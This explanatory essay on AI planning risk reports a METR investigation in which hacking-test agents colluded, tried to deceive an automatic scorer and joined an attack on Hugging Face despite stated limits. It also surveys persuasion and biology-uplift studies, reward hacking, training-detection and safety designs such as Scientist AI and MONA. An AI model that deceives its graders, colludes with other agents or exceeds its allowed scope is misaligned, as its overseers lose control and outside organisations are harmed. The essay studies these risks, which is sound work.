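In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It started tens of thousands of agents, each with a target program, a weakness to exploit, and a hidden piece of data to retrieve as proof of success. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

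Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The designers of the test estimate that the specified weakness is no use in 30% to 40% of its target programs. The agents soon worked out the hidden data by another route, but their instructions ruled out other routes, and they expected an automatic scorer to read their records and fail them. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and the attack grew out of that search. METR used AI to classify the reasons given in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

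| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of them, the scorer was the main reason. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, also gives this as the most common motive. OpenAI had not set up a scorer that read the records, so the agents could have passed by submitting the data they already had.

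The agents had a task, and attacking Hugging Face looked like a possible way to complete it. They didn't need a grudge or any long-term goal. This is close to Omohundro and Bostrom's prediction that AI would seek information and resources because these help with many goals. The agents' behaviour fits less well with the prediction that AI will try to stay in existence, since some gave up their own chance of success, or ended their own runs, so that others could learn something about the scorer. Bostrom had allowed for this exception in software that can copy itself.

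The incident also exposes a weakness in Drexler's idea of services that act within a fixed budget and then stop. Each agent had a limited budget, but some passed on their notes before they finished. One gave its research to another agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent continued the project after the first had stopped, and went on to direct hundreds of others.

In Wentworth's story about the fusion generator, the harm comes from something the user forgot to ask. Here, the instructions stated the limit, and METR found that agents often recognised in their reasoning that they were exceeding it. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A few held back, including one that refused to join and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. Between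 three and six considered alerting a human, but none did. Thorstad had found that GPT-4o could recognise a terrible plan when he described it, but the agents in July rarely stopped when they recognised that a step was wrong.

METR did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour. Rewards that a model can earn by cheating may have contributed. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested this with four games that contained loopholes, including one where a model could tamper with its own reward, and found that models trained by reinforcement learning often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in some cases, which may explain why the agents accepted assignments from one another.

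The incident is a poor guide to how often an agent would do something similar while booking operations, because a hacking test full of impossible tasks puts unusual pressure on a model to cheat. But it does show that an ordinary instruction to complete a task can lead current models to attack an outside organisation. This makes it harder to argue that only hypothetical superintelligences would take harmful intermediate steps.

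A planner that only printed its next step might have been much safer. The agents usually wrote down what they intended to do, so a person who approved each action could have stopped the attack at the start. But METR obtained about 1,300 records, many several million tokens long, which was far too much for people to read. Even at a million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours for one record and more than 30 working years for all of them. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, for most of the reading. METR warned that it could not rule out deception in the analysis.

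### Persuasion

An answer can harm people even if no program acts on it. *Artificial Influence* (2023) gives several reasons why AI might be more persuasive than people. One is that AI can draft many replies and send the one most likely to persuade. The hospital program does the same kind of search when it chooses the most convincing printout instead of the best plan.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the first experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The figures below give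 the change in agreement compared with a chat about something unrelated:

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI was also better at raising money. People gave an extra 21.3% of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, compared with an extra 6.6% after talking to a professional canvasser.

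The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This gives some support to Ngo's suggestion of a planner that writes only short descriptions, though the restricted AI was still as persuasive as an expert.

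Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. This fading would do little to protect a hospital, since a manager can approve a bad plan on the day she reads it.

The researchers instructed the models to persuade, so the experiments measure what AI can do rather than what it tends to do unprompted. The results still cast doubt on human review as a safeguard. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. A manager with expert knowledge and enough time should do better, but only if she checks the figures.

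### Instructions for a laboratory

A malicious user might also ask a model for dangerous instructions. The danger then depends on whether the user can carry them out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use leading language models, with some safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that resembled the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

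Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the main series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). But the models seemed to help with parts of the work. In a task that involved growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further on average. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

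Models appear much more helpful when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Models may help less in the laboratory partly because novices can lack the practical skill to follow a procedure, even when the model describes it correctly. In the laboratory trial, the models also often gave the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

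The laboratory result is reassuring about the models that Hong and colleagues tested, but only nine people completed the main tasks, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The trial also ended in August 2025, and its result may not hold for the models of late 2026, because better models could remove the errors in sequences and materials even if the user's manual skill did not improve.

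## Designs that keep prediction and planning apart from goals, from 2022

A current language model uses the same weights to predict, to plan and to pursue whatever goals it has. Since 2022, researchers have proposed designs that separate some of these functions, so that a system could predict or plan very well without having goals of its own. The value of such a design depends on whether training produces the separation, what happens when a user asks for a real-world plan, and whether people will use the system instead of an ordinary agent.

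### A cost that people can set

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed an architecture laid out much like the hospital program. A trained network predicts the results of actions, a separate module scores how undesirable each predicted result is, and another part searches for the actions whose results score lowest. People can change the scoring without retraining the network.

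*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies part of this idea to robot arms. Its world model learned from over a million hours of internet video, according to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field. During training, the network predicted an internal summary of hidden parts of each video instead of every pixel. It then learned from about 62 hours of robot recordings how a robot's movements change a scene. A person supplies a series of subgoals, and a planner searches for movements that should reach the next one. The arms could grasp and move objects in unfamiliar places without any reward or training for the particular task.

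The separation here comes from how the network was trained. It was never rewarded for bringing about an outcome, and it uses the same weights for whatever subgoal a person supplies, so the system has the separate goal slot that researchers could not find in the Sokoban network. But the tasks were short, and people had already done the long-range planning by choosing the subgoals. The world model is also far from complete. When allowed five guesses at what people in kitchens would do next, it scored only 39.7%.

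The cost can depend only on what the world model represents. If the network's summary of a scene leaves out whether a cup is full, spilling the contents does not raise the cost. LeCun intended the design for agents, so it does not stop the system from acting. It makes the objective easy to change, but people still have to choose one that leaves out nothing important, as with the outcome pump.

### Asking what someone would observe

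*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers a powerful predictor whose only task is prediction. Its lead author, Evan Hubinger, had also led the work on learned optimisers. A user describes some conditions and asks what someone would observe under them. A hospital manager, for example, might ask for the text of a report from a hospital that has halved its waiting list. The predictor contains the world model, and the manager supplies the objective by choosing the conditions. The predicted writers of the report do the searching, because they would have worked out how to halve the list.

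This can fail if the predictor is a deceptive agent that only behaves like a predictor, or if the people it predicts write something harmful. Asking for more also means setting less likely conditions, which adds risk, partly because an extraordinary document might be more likely to come from a hostile superintelligence than from people.

Suppose the predictor thinks there is a 1% chance that such an AI is writing the reports. The AI would produce any requested report half the time, while people would produce a report on a modest improvement one time in ten. The chance that the AI wrote that report is then

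(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 4.8%

If the manager asks for a cure for every cancer, which people would produce one time in 10,000, the chance that a hostile AI wrote the answer rises to 98%. The predictor would output what it predicts a hostile AI would write, even though it has no hostile goal itself. As with a quantilizer, a modest request is much safer than an ambitious one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that this approach can still do much better than hoping for a good outcome, mainly when the predictor assigns a low probability to a malign superintelligence already existing.

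### Theories and answers in Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning pioneer of deep learning, has developed the most detailed of these designs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it Scientist AI. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build it.

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories about what causes what, and gives each a probability in light of the data. An inference machine takes a question and some conditions, and returns the probability that an answer is true. The probability of a theory is proportional to

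2^(−length of the theory in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

Suppose two theories might explain the results of last year's Saturday operations. According to the longer theory, tired staff make Saturdays dangerous, and a new Saturday rota has a 40% chance of harming a patient. According to the shorter one, the problems were bad luck, and the chance is 1%. The longer theory needs three more bits, which divides its weight by 8, but it makes the observed results four times as likely. It ends up with a probability of 1/3, and the short theory with 2/3. The inference machine averages their predictions:

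1/3 × 40% + 2/3 × 1% = 14%

A system that relied only on the more likely theory would report 1%. Bengio and his co-authors consider this kind of overconfidence a serious danger. Ordinary training does little to prevent it, because a network can end up with any one explanation that fits the data.

The designs separate the world model from the inference machine because describing how the world works can be far simpler than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page, but choosing good moves takes a large network. Once the world model has the rules, it can generate as many practice examples as the inference machine needs. In most subjects nobody can list all the theories, so both parts have to be neural networks that approximate the calculation. As of the 2025 paper, researchers had tried such methods only on specialised theories short enough for a fairly small network to write.

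The design also treats text differently from how a language model does. If a memo claims that Saturday operations save money, the training data records that its writer made the claim on a certain date. Whether Saturday operations save money is a separate statement, and the system has to assign it a probability. Suppose nine memos out of ten make the claim because the finance director likes to hear it. A language model continuing a new memo would probably repeat the claim, whereas Scientist AI should treat the director's preference as a good explanation for the memos and assign the claim a lower probability.

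### Why it might have no goals

Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency needs three things: intelligence, the means to affect the world, and goal-directedness, which they define as favouring one outcome over another when all else is equal. Their design aims for the first, restricts the second to printing probabilities, and tries to eliminate the third. They give several reasons why it should succeed:

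- Training compares the system's probabilities with a fixed set of data, so nothing that happens after an answer can earn a reward.
- A question whose conditions are consistent has exactly one correct probability, which leaves no freedom to choose an answer for its effects.
- The system keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot carry a plan from one to the next.
- Users can ask about a world in which nobody reads the answer, as with the counterfactual oracle.
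- A hidden agenda makes a theory longer. Ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less probable, unless they help to explain the data.

The argument from a single correct answer applies only to a perfectly trained system. A real network will make mistakes, which could in principle serve a goal. The penalty for length applies to the theories that the network writes down, not to its internal computation. Some true theories also have to describe people who scheme, since nobody can predict fraud without modelling them. Bengio and his co-authors want the system to understand such people without becoming like them, and whether training can achieve that is an empirical question.

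The LessWrong post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that the system would have the same alignment failures as agents. It also questions whether an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. LawZero's later work relies less on preventing self-modelling, because the predictor is supposed to forecast the effects of its own answers.

### The safety case of 2026

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned the informal reasons into a mathematical argument. Its central requirement is consequence invariance, which means that training must never favour a predictor because of what its answers would cause, although the predictor may learn to forecast those consequences.

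Bengio and his co-authors illustrate the idea with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The published forecast influences the move, so any forecast between 25% and 75% is self-fulfilling. A forecaster with the goal of bringing the number to 5 could publish a high chance of "up" whenever it was below 5 and a low chance whenever it was above, and every forecast would be accurate. A consequence-invariant forecaster has to treat up and down symmetrically. It must give "up" at 3 the same chance as "down" at −3, and at 0 it must give each 50%, so it cannot steer the number to 5 from every starting point. It could still steer the number to 0, because pushing towards 0 from both sides is symmetric. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge this gap. They require symmetry only of the training process, because a partly trained network will inevitably make some asymmetric errors.

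Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when all possible predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective. *C* is the most that training can multiply this share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If *C* is a billion, the limit is 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

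Belrose and Pope had objected to counting possible networks because training is not equally likely to produce each one. This theorem allows for that objection by including *C*, but somebody still has to show that *C* is small. Bengio and his co-authors argue that it should be, since consequence-invariant training does not directly favour dangerous predictors, though they have not measured *C* in a trained system.

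They expect *R* to be tiny because they consider only harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones. Suppose a harmful plan can succeed only if the predictor wrongly judges 20 separate steps to be safe, and it has a 1% chance of making each error. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 20 is 1 in 10^40. But if the predictor mistakenly trusts one dishonest supplier who is involved in every step, that belief could cause all 20 errors. The argument is much stronger for independent errors than for errors with a common cause.

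As further protection, a guardrail estimates the probability of a specified harm with and without the release of each answer, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log odds by more than a set limit. If the limit is 1, ten answers that each raise the log odds by 0.5 would all pass, yet together they could raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 13%. The safety case therefore sets a separate limit for the whole series of answers.

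The design was still incomplete in July 2026. Bengio and his co-authors had specified what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but had no finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions.

A LawZero experiment shows why such tests could be difficult. Language models with 8 to 32 billion weights could detect when researchers had masked some of their activations or added random noise to them, and could learn to tell the two apart. Developers sometimes use masking during training and noise afterwards, so a model might be able to tell whether it is being trained. A system with hidden goals could then behave well only while training could still change it.

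### Rewarding a step before its result is known

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, changed the training of agents instead of replacing them. Rohin Shah, who had discussed the planner debate with Yudkowsky in 2021, helped to set the project's goals. The method's full name is "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task strengthens all the earlier steps that led to it. MONA cuts this link and has an overseer judge each step by how useful it is likely to be:

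- Ordinary training: value of a step = its reward + the rewards of all later steps
- MONA: value of a step = its reward + the overseer's forecast of its usefulness

Suppose the hospital's agent first writes a test for a good rota, then writes a rota and earns 10 points if the rota passes. The rota passes a strict test half the time and a lenient one every time.

| Test | Average later reward | Overseer's forecast |
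|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 8 |
| Lenient | 10 | 2 |

Ordinary training teaches the agent to write lenient tests, because the later reward strengthens that choice. Under MONA, the agent learns to write strict tests. It still earns points for passing them, but those points affect only how it writes rotas. Farquhar and his co-authors ran experiments with loan applications, a simple grid world and test-driven programming, in which a programmer writes the tests before the code. They concluded that the method can reduce reward hacking that takes several steps.

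Under MONA, the world model, the search and any learned objective can all be in one network. The method limits how far ahead training encourages that network to scheme. A single step that impresses the overseer without being useful still earns approval, so MONA does not prevent flattery or misleading output.

MONA limits the agent's capability because it relies on the overseer's foresight. Suppose an unusual test would lead to much better rotas, but the overseer doesn't see why and gives it a 3. Ordinary training could reinforce the test because of its results, whereas MONA would teach the agent to avoid it. The agent can therefore learn to carry out a strategy better than its overseer, but will struggle to learn one that the overseer would not recognise as good. AlphaGo became superhuman by learning from results, which led it to play moves that experts would have marked down.

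### A plan for the real hospital

The four designs put the parts of a planner in different places:

| Design | World model | Search | Objective | Protection against goals of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's architecture | Separate network | Separate planner | Cost that people set | Users can change the cost |
| Conditioned predictor | Inside the predictor | Done by the predicted writers | The user's conditions | Training only to predict |
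| Scientist AI | Theories with probabilities | Separate code that asks questions | Written into that code | Training ignores the effects of answers |
| MONA | Inside the agent | Inside the agent | Whatever training instils | Later results earn earlier steps no reward |

A manager could easily turn Scientist AI into a planner. She could ask how likely the waiting list is to fall below 4,000 under each of the 1,024 plans, and choose the plan with the highest probability. If a program did this every week, carried out the winning plan and included the results in the next set of questions, the whole system would be an agent. Bengio and colleagues described this route in 2025 and warned that asking for action plans could bring back instrumental goals, even though training never used a reward.

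Searching for plans also weakens the 2026 safety argument, which relies on the predictor's errors being uncoordinated. Turner's objection to searching for highly rated plans applies here too, since a wide enough search will find plans whose harm the predictor underestimates, even if its errors are uncoordinated. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse and agents built around the predictor from their argument. LawZero is now researching such agents.

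Their guardrail could still catch harms that an ordinary oracle would miss. In Wentworth's story of the fusion generator, nobody asks whether people could turn the design into a bomb. A guardrail that always checks whether releasing a design would lead to many deaths might stop it even if the user never thought of bombs. But somebody has to define the harms, and Bengio and his co-authors concede that writing a definition able to withstand strong optimisation might amount to solving the alignment problem. They use their definition only to check answers, so it doesn't have to be perfect, but a planner that searches for plans the guardrail will pass subjects the definition to that kind of optimisation.

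LeCun's planner is meant to work on the real situation, so it is only as safe as its cost function. The risk from a conditioned predictor depends on how extraordinary a plan the user requests. MONA is the only one of the four whose safety relies on a person or another system judging individual steps in training. This helps only if at least one step of a harmful plan looks bad by itself.

### Whether people would use a safer system

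Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports an interview in which Bengio said he was increasingly confident that AI without hidden goals was possible. He also acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still pursuing agents because of the prospect of quick profits and lower costs. Gwern described this commercial pressure in 2016.

LawZero claims that its design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the predictor by itself, since the same training is supposed to make it both accurate and honest. But the claim does not cover how the predictor compares with an agent that learns by acting. If Saturday operations go badly, such an agent can adjust immediately, while Scientist AI can learn from the results only when developers include them in a new training run. A user could describe the results in the next question,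 but that would be a step towards turning the predictor into an agent.

Using Scientist AI as a guardrail partly avoids this competition, because companies could keep their agents and have the predictor check each action. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio thinks a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero started with about $30 million and just over a dozen researchers, far too little to train a system as large as those of the biggest companies. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method on open-source models first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a full-sized version.

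A guardrail would also have to raise very few false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions to complete a task, and the guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions. The guardrail would interrupt 99% of tasks at least once. With one false alarm in 10,000 actions, it would interrupt only 5%. Companies whose agents stop on almost every task would be tempted to raise the threshold for blocking an action, which would let more dangerous actions through.

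MONA would be easier to adopt because developers could apply it to the agents they already train. They would lose the most on tasks where agents find strategies that no overseer would approve in advance, and companies may want superhuman agents most for those tasks. A hospital that only wants to fill the slots left by cancelled operations would lose very little, since a manager can easily tell whether each booking makes sense.
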